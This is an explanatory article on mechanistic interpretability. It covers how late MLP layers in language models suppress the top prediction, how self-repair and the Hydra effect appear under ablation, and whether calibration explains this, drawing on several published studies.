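# How late MLP layers suppress a language model's top prediction, and how they respond to ablation

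## What late-layer erasure is and how it is measured

In some language models, MLP layers near the output lower the score of the token the model is about to predict. When researchers remove an earlier component that was raising that score, these layers lower it less.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported both the suppression by late MLP layers and their response to ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. They suggested that the MLP layers were erasing part of what earlier layers had written. Whether that interpretation holds depends on how a model computes its scores and what happens when a researcher removes a component.

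### How a model arrives at a logit

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

The model computes its logits from the input through a stack of attention layers and MLP layers. An attention layer consists of heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, often several thousand, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the layer's output in proportion to how strongly it fires.

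Each layer reads a running vector and adds its output to it, without overwriting the outputs of earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Heads in the same layer also add their outputs independently, so the sum can be split further, into the outputs of single heads and single neurons.

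Whatever a layer adds therefore stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. For instance, some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. They called this "memory management" and guessed that it happens because the stream is crowded, since one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

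After the last layer the model divides the stream by a single number, the normalisation scale $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the stream's entries (RMSNorm). LayerNorm, the other common variant, subtracts the mean first. With $e$ for the embedding, $a^l$ and $m^l$ for the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$, $z$ for the final $d$-dimensional stream and $G$ for a learned gain,

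$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(e + \sum_{l}\,(a^l + m^l)\Big)\,G\,W_U, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} z_i^2}.$$

Everything here is a sum except $\sigma$, which depends on the whole residual stream. If $\sigma$ is held fixed at its value from the actual run, each logit is a sum of contributions, one per component.

### Direct effect and total effect

A component's contribution to that total is its direct effect. This is calculated by dividing the component's output by the frozen scale, multiplying by the unembedding, and taking the entry for the token of interest. McGrath and colleagues use the model's top prediction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the token that actually comes next in the text, which matches the top prediction only when the model is right. Both papers also centre the logits by subtracting their average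 over the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so centring gives a component that raises all logits equally a direct effect of zero.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of some token, a later MLP layer subtracts 1.4, and everything else adds 8.0. The logit is then 8.6. The head's direct effect is +2.0 and the MLP layer's is −1.4.

The total effect comes from an experiment instead of a decomposition. Replace the component's output with something else, run the rest of the model so that every later layer can respond to the change, and compare the new logit with the old one. This replacement is an ablation. (Terms vary between papers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the input as the cause and the component as one route for its influence, so they call the same measurement a natural indirect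 effect.)

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had started from the expectation that it would be at least as large, because ablating the head removes its +2.0 and also any input it gave to later layers, which should lower the logit further. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows the same shortfall with sets of small components, single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads, in a model of GPT-2 small's size. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction lowered its logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their direct effects.

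### What to put in the component's place

An ablation has to write something where the component's output was, and Oskin notes that nothing in the architecture favours one choice.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest option, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the rest of the model, and it may never occur in normal use. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on a different input, so the replacement is at least a vector the model generates. A single draw is noisy, so McGrath and colleagues ablated with outputs from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the effects, rather than averaging the activations and ablating once.

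How well any of these methods simulates removing a component is debatable. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that most of the damage measured under all three comes from something other than the component's absence. They instead replace the component's output with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a related complaint. Their prompts come in pairs, one true statement and one false, and they place every possible replacement value $v$ on a scale

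$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the component's two activations on the pair and $\Delta$ is the partner prompt's activation minus the presented prompt's. The intact model sits at $\lambda = +1$. At 0 the component carries no information about which statement it saw, and at −1 it carries the wrong answer at full strength. Zero ablation lands on 0 only if the midpoint happens to be zero. Mean ablation over a balanced set lands there on average, but on single pairs it went as far out as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set is close to a coin flip between +1, which changes nothing, and −1.

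### One intact network, two outcomes

If we ablate the head in the example by replacing its output with zero, and keep the normalisation scale fixed, the change in the logit depends on why the MLP layer was contributing −1.4. We can't determine this from the direct effects alone.

If the MLP's −1.4 was a response to the head's output, ablating the head removes that effect too. The logit then falls by only 0.6, to 8.0, although the head's direct effect was 2.0. If the −1.4 had some other cause, it remains, and the logit falls to 6.6.

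| | Intact | Head ablated, MLP was reacting to it | Head ablated, MLP had another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late MLP layer | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Everything else | +8.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Logit | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Change in logit | | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Self-repair | | 1.4 | 0 |

The bottom row follows the definition that Rushing and Nanda give:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

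the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. When the MLP layer was reacting, this is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Otherwise it is −2.0 − (−2.0) = 0. The change in direct effect matters because a resampled head rarely contributes exactly nothing. If the replacement output still adds +0.5, and the MLP layer always cancels 70 percent of whatever the head writes, the logit becomes 8.0 + 0.5 − 0.35 = 8.15. That is a change of −0.45 against a change in direct effect of −1.5, and the self-repair is 1.05, again 70 percent of what went missing.

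Erasure occurs when a later component responds to what an earlier component wrote towards a token by partly cancelling it. If the earlier component's output is removed, the cancellation weakens, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Their definition of erasure requires this causal link. A third component, upstream of both an attention head and an MLP layer, could raise one's contribution to the token and lower the other's without the head and the layer affecting each other. That would not be erasure, though it would look the same in the intact run.

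So a negative direct effect does not establish erasure, and negative direct effects are very common. Oskin added up all the contributions against the predicted token in 18 models and found that, at the median, they were seven times the net contribution in its favour. This is not specific to the predicted token. Where two tokens competed for a position, Oskin found no difference between the weight pushing down the loser and the weight pushing down any other token. An MLP layer with a direct effect of −1.4 might be part of that background.

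### Showing that one component responds to another

One way to test for the link is to ablate the head and measure the change in the MLP layer's direct effect. Another is to leave the head intact and remove its output from the suspected eraser's input. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, did this in a four-layer model, where six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the direction opposite to one head in the first. In a normal run, only 0.12 of the early head's output was left in the stream after the third layer's attention. When they subtracted that output from what the later heads copy, 0.91 was left, so most of the opposition was a response to the early head.

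A gentler test is to scale the earlier layer's output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write partly against the layer just before it, and that MLP layers account for most of this opposition. To rule out a common cause, they scaled the earlier layer's output from zero to double, and the opposition grew almost linearly.

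Janiak and colleagues track a direction in the residual stream, and Patrawala and colleagues track the angle between whole output vectors, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Both experiments show that transformers learn to cancel their own earlier output, but neither is about the top token's logit. The claim that late MLP layers cancel the model's top prediction is narrower and needs its own evidence.

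### The toy model

McGrath and colleagues boil the problem down to one equation. An input $u$ sets an early component to $x = u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $f$ stands for whatever comes later. Which functions $f$ make the total effect of setting $x$ to zero vanish? They give two:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

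With erasure, the intact output is $u - u = 0$. If $x is set to zero, $f$ also becomes zero, so the output is still 0. With self-repair, $f$ is zero in the intact network, and the output $u$ comes entirely from $x$. If $x$ is set to zero, $f$ supplies $u$ instead, so the output is still $u$. $f$ can do this only because it has access to $u$ by a route that bypasses $x$.

An experimenter who measures only the total effect gets zero in both cases and might conclude that $x$ is unimportant. In one intact network, $x$ has no net influence on the output because something downstream cancels it. But in the other, $x$ alone produces the output, and a backup replaces it when $x$ is ablated.

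The definition of self-repair from the previous example does not separate an eraser from a backup either. In both cases the output changes by 0 and the direct effect of $x$ changes by $-u$, so the formula returns $u$. That definition therefore counts both as self-repair, whereas in the toy model the term names only the backup. Telling them apart requires measuring the later component's direct effect before the ablation as well as after. The ablation moves an eraser's direct effect from negative towards zero and raises a backup's from zero or a small positive value.

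In the running example, the head and MLP layer correspond to $f = -0.7x$, a partial eraser that leaves the head with a net influence of 0.6.

### What else the self-repair figure contains

Self-repair is a net figure. Suppose a third layer depends on the head, and its contribution falls by 0.5 when the head is ablated. The logit then ends at 7.5 and self-repair is 0.9, even though the MLP layer's suppression has weakened by the full 1.4. If losses like this are large enough, self-repair becomes negative. Rushing and Nanda classify this as downstream breakage when the head was helping the token.

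The normalisation scale contributes too. Removing a component usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every centred logit stretches. If no other component changes, and $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the MLP layer still contributes −1.4 and the scale shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by 0.02 × 8.6 − 1.02 × 2.0 = −1.87 instead of −2.0. This is 0.13 logits of self-repair, even though no component responded to the ablation.

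Later changes in attention layers count towards the same total, and the name "Hydra effect" properly refers to these changes. McGrath and colleagues coined it for a later attention layer that contributes more when an earlier one is ablated, after the mythical animal that grew new heads. They treat the behavior of late MLP layers as a separate finding, though the two effects often appear in the same experiment and later writers tend to call both self-repair.

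Ahmad and colleagues would drop the word repair. They write a later unit's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with $\lambda$ the strength of the upstream signal on the scale above, and call the unit a counterweight when $\gamma$ is negative. Their $E$ measures the unit's total effect on a true-or-false verdict and not a direct effect on the top token, but the form carries over. The MLP layer that reacts to the head has own = 0 and $\gamma$ = −1.4; the one with another cause has own = −1.4 and $\gamma$ = 0. A real layer could well be a mixture. With own = −0.4 and $\gamma$ = −1.0 it looks the same in the intact run, and taking the signal to zero leaves a logit of 7.6 and a self-repair of 1.0. On this account the opposition was there all along, and the ablation merely releases it.

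## The evidence, from whole layers to single neurons

While trying to automate ablation studies, McGrath and colleagues began to look at how a network changes after an ablation. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with 32 layers, each an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. They prompted it with 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, so the model had to recall a fact to get the next token right.

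The Chinchilla model compensates for ablation even though its developers trained it without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. In earlier work on GPT-2 small, researchers found attention heads that took over from ablated ones and guessed that dropout had taught the model to cope with missing parts.

### Ablating whole layers

For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues ran the intact model and recorded every layer's direct effect on the top token. They then resample-ablated one layer at the last position, averaging over 15 alternative prompts, and recorded the direct effects again. Layers before the ablated one can't change, so any difference in later layers is a response to the ablation.

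In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top token, which is the Hydra effect. The other attention layers hardly changed. The direct effects of the MLP layers kept the same pattern across depth, but many shrank. Layers that had pushed the top token down now pushed it down less.

They called this evidence "largely anecdotal" and went on to ablate every layer on every prompt. To put the response into one number, they defined the compensatory effect. When attention layer $k$ of $L$ is the ablated one,

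$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The MLP sum starts at $k$ because MLP layer $k$ comes after attention layer $k$. In the running example, the MLP layer goes from −1.4 to 0, so the compensatory effect is 1.4.

At each depth they fitted a straight line between the ablated layer's direct effect and the compensatory effect. Early layers show no clear relation because they have almost no direct effect to compensate for, although ablating them does a lot of damage. Very late layers have few layers after them that could respond. For the layers in between, the relation is strong, and at layer 23 the line explains 92 percent of the variance. The slope is below 1 at every layer past 13, so the compensation is incomplete. It is strongest at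 the middle layers, where it restores about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Both numbers measure the total response of the attention and MLP layers, so neither isolates erasure. In the running example, an attention layer that gained 1.0 and an MLP layer that relaxed by only 0.4 would also restore 70 percent. The 92 percent measures how closely the response follows the loss, not how large the response is, so layers that restored exactly a tenth of every loss would score 100 percent.

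McGrath and colleagues split the response by layer type, and the balance shifts with depth. When they ablated early layers, changes in attention made up much more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers. So the 92 percent figure mostly reflects the response of MLP layers, even though the paper at one point attributes it to the Hydra effect. The 70 percent figure has no such breakdown.

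They claim that late MLP layers in the intact model "often" reduce the probability of the top token. They found this for whole layers, in one model and on one kind of prompt.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda changed most of this setup. They ablated single attention heads, used ordinary text from The Pile (a large public training corpus), and measured the effect on the token that actually came next. Their models included GPT-2, Llama-7B and several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. Most of the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments used a million tokens.

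A single head strongly raises the correct token's logit at only a small share of positions, so the analysis focused mainly on the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens, ablating a head in the later layers often lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head had been contributing. This repair was partial on average, and most of these ablations still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

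The repair was also very noisy. In Pythia-410M, they plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads. Even for two heads with clear repair on average, the amount varied enormously from token to token. Another head had substantial direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the results of ablating it. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original direct effect, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head than with it.

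Rushing and Nanda expected ablating single heads to give cleaner results than ablating whole layers, which they thought was too drastic. They concluded instead that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues dispute this. Some of the scatter might come from the method. McGrath and colleagues needed 15 replacements per prompt to get a stable average, while the procedure here, as described, takes the replacement from one other text. The text used here also varies far more than a set of factual prompts.

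### Inside the last MLP layer

Rushing and Nanda looked at single neurons in Pythia-160M to see what the MLP layers were doing. They chose a head in the second-to-last layer, the latest layer whose heads can affect the last MLP layer. Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so the last MLP layer can't respond to heads in its own layer.

They ablated the head and kept the 2 percent of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they then picked the neuron whose direct effect rose the most. In most cases this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation, which is anti-erasure. But on the same tokens, the MLP layer as a whole almost always raised the correct token's logit, often by a lot.

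This qualifies the claim that late MLP layers suppress the model's prediction. In Pythia-160M the layer as a whole promotes the token, and the suppression comes from some of its neurons. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, since they differ in model, text and token. The choice of token could be especially important because the model's top guess on ordinary text is often wrong, and an MLP layer that pushes a wrong guess down may be pushing the correct token up. Still, the Chinchilla result doesn't establish that late MLP layers in other models have a negative direct effect.

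Picking the neuron that rose the most also creates a selection problem. Suppose ablating a head just makes many neurons fire more weakly, regardless of what they write. Neurons that were pushing against the token would then push against it less and appear as repairers, while neurons that were pushing for it would appear as losses. A list of the top repairers would consist mostly of suppressors even if the layer as a whole repaired nothing. Rushing and Nanda avoid the worst of this here by choosing tokens on which the whole layer repaired, but a single neuron's repair still can't be read as the layer's.

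They next measured how concentrated the repair is, using one head each in Llama-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. This time they kept the tokens on which the head's own direct effect was largest, and divided each neuron's repair by that direct effect. In Llama-7B, the top neuron in a layer of 11,008 made up for 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. They also report their impression, without a statistic, that a few top neurons together often matched most of the layer's repair.

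Other neurons in the layer change too. By the paper's estimate, about 60 percent of the neurons barely change, while the other 40 percent change slightly, some up and some down, and largely cancel out. These small changes are substantial in total, since in Pythia-410M the top 1,000 repairing neurons, about a quarter of the layer, account for only around half of the total absolute change. The repair from the top neurons can exceed the head's whole direct effect, with losses elsewhere in the layer offsetting part of it.

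Some repairing neurons are not erasers. In the two Pythia models and GPT-2 small, the top repairing neurons typically had negative direct effects in the intact run, as erasure requires. In Llama-7B, only the top one did. The neurons ranked below it repaired without having first suppressed the token, so they are closer to the backup in the toy model.

The neurons that do the repairing also vary with the text. Rushing and Nanda took the 2 percent of tokens where the Pythia-160M head was repaired most and listed the ten most repairing neurons for each. No neuron made the list on more than 16 percent of the tokens. The same neurons often repaired at several positions within one prompt, but the neurons could differ between prompts. So researchers can't find one fixed set of eraser neurons and switch it off before running ablations. Different neurons probably suppress different kinds of token.

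### Repair through the normalisation scale

Some repair involves no neurons or heads. Rushing and Nanda noticed this with heads in the last layer of the Pythia models. Only the final normalisation comes after these heads, yet ablating them lowered the logit by less than their direct effect.

This happens because when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components usually predict it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point in that direction and restore the length. The smaller scale then stretches the logits, as described earlier.

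The effect can be large for a weak head. Take a token with a logit of 15 and a head that contributes 0.5 to it, and suppose that ablating the head makes $S/S'$, the old scale divided by the new one, equal to 1.02. By the formula that Rushing and Nanda derived for this case,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21.$$

The head's direct effect fell by 0.5, but the logit fell by only 0.21. The other 0.29 is self-repair, and no MLP layer contributed to it. It came from a 2 percent change in scale, which offset more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit, and the head supplied only a thirtieth of that.

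At the same scale change, ablating any head that contributes less than about 0.29 raises the logit instead of lowering it. This is one way repair can exceed 100 percent, which Rushing and Nanda observed when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Oskin found something similar in GPT-2, where removing the components that most favoured a token raised that token's raw logit.

Ablation usually shrinks the scale. On the tokens where another last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the scale shrank 91 percent of the time under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation.

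Rushing and Nanda estimated normalisation's contribution to self-repair by adding up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, then attributing the remaining self-repair to normalisation. Their derivation gives a contribution of roughly 30 percent of the ablated head's direct effect. The paper's introduction and discussion instead describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which the derivation does not support. The two shares can be far apart. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and self-repair restores 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30 percent of the direct effect and 60 percent of the self-repair.

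The number also depends on how they averaged. On many tokens, normalisation repairs more than the head's entire direct effect, and dividing by a small direct effect gives absurd percentages, so they capped each token's value between 0 and 100 percent. The cap at 0 raises the average, while the cap at 100 lowers it. They acknowledge that the result could partly mean that normalisation repairs more than the head contributed in 30 percent of cases, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

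Ahmad and colleagues get a much smaller figure, with renormalisation explaining at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked in four instruction-tuned models. But their intervention replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a prompt with the opposite answer, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm. They also measure compensation as a change in one unit's effect on a true-or-false verdict. The two estimates are of different quantities, so the lower one doesn't refute the higher one.

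None of this explains anti-erasure, because a smaller scale makes every contribution larger in size, including the negative ones. If only the scale changed, shrinking by 2 percent, an MLP layer at −1.4 would go to −1.43 and appear to suppress the token more. McGrath and colleagues instead found that suppression weakened, as it also did in the Pythia neurons.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the Chinchilla experiment on a recent model by measuring late MLP layers' direct effects on the top token before and after ablating earlier attention layers. Several papers from 2026 report experiments similar to parts of it.

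Oskin's count of opposing contributions covers single units throughout the network and doesn't separate out late MLP layers. The layer-to-layer opposition that Patrawala and colleagues describe is probably a different phenomenon, since it is absent in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda found anti-erasure neurons.

The most direct evidence points against late-layer suppression. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, so often uses a word after being told not to. The model answered 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, with and without a ban on that word. Rana calculated the direct effect of each attention and MLP layer on the word's first token.

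In the last six layers (22 to 27), every MLP layer pushed the word's logit up on average, both with and without the ban, and the push grew sharply towards the end. On prompts where the model would otherwise have given the word a probability of at least 0.8, the last MLP layer added 9.7 logits when the model obeyed the ban and 12.4 when it didn't. Only attention pushed the word down, by 1.2 and 0.8 logits respectively. In the Chinchilla model, the downward push came from the MLP layers instead.

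These logits are not centred, so part of the MLP push could be a rise shared by the whole vocabulary, which would not change any probabilities. A shared rise is unlikely to explain the whole push, because without the ban, the probability that Rana read off the residual stream for these words climbed from near zero to over 0.9 across the same layers. Something in those layers was raising the word relative to other tokens, and the attention contributions were turning negative. The late MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct therefore most likely promote the top token on balance for prompts like these.

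That leaves open whether they also erase. Rana did not ablate the earlier components that promote the word, so the experiment can't show how the MLP layers would respond, and it didn't examine anything smaller than a whole layer. Ahmad and colleagues studied single neurons in the same model. One neuron in layer 27 works against the model's correct true-or-false verdict in the intact run, and this effect weakens as they withdraw the upstream signal. The task is different, but a layer that adds around ten logits to a likely answer can evidently also contain neurons that subtract, much like the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M.

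## Why a model might suppress its own best guess

Training rewards a language model for putting probability on the token that comes next, so a neuron that lowers the probability of the most likely token seems to work against that goal. McGrath and colleagues had no firm explanation, but one of the open questions at the end of their paper is whether the suppression has a "recalibration" effect. They didn't pursue the idea, though it is the easiest explanation to make precise.

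### How lowering the top token can reduce the loss

A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with 80 percent probability are right 80 percent of the time. Training pushes models towards calibration because the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

Suppose there are two candidates, and the model's favourite is right 80 percent of the time. If the model gives its favourite a probability of 99 percent, the expected loss is

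$$-0.8 \ln 0.99 - 0.2 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.93.$$

Nearly all of this loss comes from the one case in five where the favourite is wrong and the loss is 4.6. If the model instead assigns the favourite 80 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.50, the lowest it can get without better information. Going from 99 to 80 percent requires cutting the gap between the two logits by about 3.2, from 4.6 to 1.4. More generally, if $p$ is the probability the model gives its favourite and $a$ is how often the favourite is right, the expected loss changes with the logit gap at a rate of $p - a$. Training therefore shrinks the gap when the model is overconfident and widens it when the model is underconfident.

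This is a reason to suppress the top token, but it doesn't yet explain anti-erasure. A late layer could subtract a constant 3.2 from the top token's score, and the subtraction would stay the same when a researcher ablated a head that promoted that token. But a constant would be a bad rule, because the second-ranked token would become the top prediction whenever the lead was below 3.2.

Removing a fixed share of the lead avoids that problem. For example, a layer that removes 70 percent turns a lead of 4.6 into 1.4. If we ablate a head that supplied 2.0 of the lead, the lead reaching the layer is only 2.6. The layer then removes 1.8 instead of 3.2, without anything in the model needing to detect that the head is missing, and leaves a lead of 0.8. Ablating the head therefore lowers the final lead by only 0.6, the same as in the running example.

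Calibration still doesn't explain why the earlier layers overshoot, since training could have made the promoting heads weaker instead. One possible reason is that heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs. If several respond to the same clue, their outputs can add up to too large a boost, which only a later component can correct. This explanation is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it.

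### The final layer of GPT-2

The most direct early evidence comes from Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts asking for the capital of a country and read the capital's probability off the residual stream at each depth. In the final layer, this probability fell after the attention heads and again after the MLP.

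Most heads in that layer attend to the first token of the prompt. Lv and colleagues found that many of these heads are active, even though researchers often take attention to the first token as a sign that a head is idle. They copy frequent tokens such as "the" and "and" from that position, which lowers the answer's probability. When Lv and colleagues made the heads attend only to the last position, the capital's probability after attention rose from 13.41 to 31.68 percent.

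They fitted the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs and the incoming stream, plus a constant vector. They compared this vector with an "average" token, the mean of all tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by each token's frequency in the training text. In GPT-2 medium and large, the relevant part of the constant vector pointed from the correct answer towards the average token. In GPT-2 small, the vector resembled the average token but didn't point clearly away from the answer.

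In GPT-2 small, countering the attention mechanism raised the capital's final probability from 5.53 to 15.51 percent, and countering the MLP as well raised it to 25.93 percent. The attention step was larger in log-odds (1.14 against 0.65), so the MLP accounted for less of the suppression here.

Lv and colleagues call this a universal mechanism against overconfidence, and they also saw the drop in other models, including Llama-2 7B. But they tested the average-token account of the MLP only in the GPT-2 family, because they lacked token frequencies for the other models' training data. They describe that part as "anecdotal".

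The higher probabilities also don't show that the purpose of the suppression was calibration. The experiment measured the probability the model gave to a known correct answer, so any change that raised this probability would look like an improvement. Calibration also depends on how confident the model is when its top prediction is wrong. The experiment would have to include those cases and show that the edited model becomes overconfident on them.

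With a probability of 5.53 percent, the capital may not have been the model's top token. Lv and colleagues note that without examples in the prompt, the model tends to continue with a "safe" word such as "not". A low probability for the capital could be reasonable, because it isn't the next word in many sentences that begin this way.

The MLP mechanism doesn't meet the definition of erasure either, because a constant vector wouldn't shrink if a promoting head were missing. In the final MLP of GPT-2 small, the fit gave the incoming stream a weight of only 0.01, whereas cancellation would need a clearly negative weight. Two layers earlier, the results look more like erasure. The fit for that layer's MLP gave negative weights to ten of the twelve heads just before it, the most negative being −0.64. These weights are correlations across prompts, not responses to an ablation.

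### Neurons that regulate confidence

There is better evidence that some final-layer neurons reduce the model's confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied two kinds of these neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but barely change any logit directly. They write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen of these directions out of 768. Writing into them increases the norm of the residual stream and so raises the normalisation scale, which shrinks every other component's contribution. If the scale rises by 10 percent, a lead of 4.6 logits falls to 4.2. This flattens the whole distribution but hardly changes the order of the tokens.

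To check this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced single neurons' activations with their averages, first letting the scale change and then holding it fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

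They also found that one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong, the same tradeoff as in the two-candidate example. On text that repeats an earlier passage, where the model can predict most tokens by copying, capping this neuron at its earlier average cut the output's entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70 percent. The model therefore became much more confident without the neuron's extra activity.

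Earlier components also drive the neuron, as erasure requires. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of the attention heads that do the copying, its activation fell nearly to its level on the first copy of the text. But McGrath and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed when they calculated direct effects. An entropy neuron has almost no direct effect under that condition, so it can't account for the negative direct effects they saw. If an ablation makes an entropy neuron fire less, the result appears as repair through the normalisation scale.

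Token-frequency neurons change the logits directly, raising or lowering each one in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Whether such a neuron lowers the top token's logit therefore depends on how common that token is. One in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which moves the output closer to the overall token frequencies because the model overpredicts common tokens on average. In GPT-2, the final MLP's constant vector instead promotes common tokens, so the direction that counts as "steering towards the average" differs between models.

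Gurnee and colleagues described a third kind, suppression neurons, in 2024. To find them, researchers multiply a neuron's output weights by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. A suppression neuron sharply lowers the scores of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, while a prediction neuron raises the scores of a few. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that prediction neurons are most common about 85 percent of the way through a model and that suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

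Neurons that each suppress a few tokens are the kind that most resembles the neurons behind anti-erasure. Rushing and Nanda suggest this link, since it would explain why different neurons do the repair on different prompts.

However, the weights don't show which token a neuron suppresses in a given context. Suppression flattens the distribution if it hits the top token and sharpens it if it hits competing tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that both happen, along with the removal of old features. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the intermediate prediction rises in the last layers, which suggests that suppression of the top token sometimes has the larger effect.

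The method is also less reliable for many newer models, whose MLP layers use gating. A gated neuron can have a negative activation, which reverses the effect of its output weights, so a neuron whose weights suggest that it suppresses a token could be promoting it. Oskin found that in these models nearly half of the components that carry a prediction have negative activations.

### Does confidence fall in the upper layers?

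If late suppression serves calibration, calibration should improve towards the output. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked calibration across the layers of several open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and found a phase in the upper layers that corrects the model's confidence. This finding fits the explanation but doesn't identify which components make the correction.

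*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* reports that, across 12 datasets and five models, the probability of the final token followed a largely similar path through the layers whether the model was certain or uncertain. This is harder to explain if late layers adjust their suppression to how reliable each guess is, because the paths should then separate near the end. But the result is compatible with a layer that reduces every top guess's lead by the same proportion, and small differences in suppression might not show up in whole-model probabilities.

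### Other explanations

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader idea, iterative inference, in which the residual stream already contains a rough prediction and each layer moves it closer to the true next token. A layer would correct token scores that are too high or too low, so calibrating the top token is one case of this. If an ablation removes something that was pushing the token's score too high, later layers have less to correct.

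Rushing and Nanda's evidence comes from attention heads. They multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the head's own input. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, as if the work were already done. Other heads contributed more, and the heads that copy repeated text don't seem to be repaired at all. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads probably don't work iteratively.

Patrawala and colleagues provide newer evidence from whole layers. In the five model families where adjacent layers oppose each other, the next layer almost completely cancels some of the directions the previous one wrote and strengthens others by about half. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this directly. The opposition is learned, since it was absent in OLMo 7B after 5 percent of training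 but present by 21 percent.

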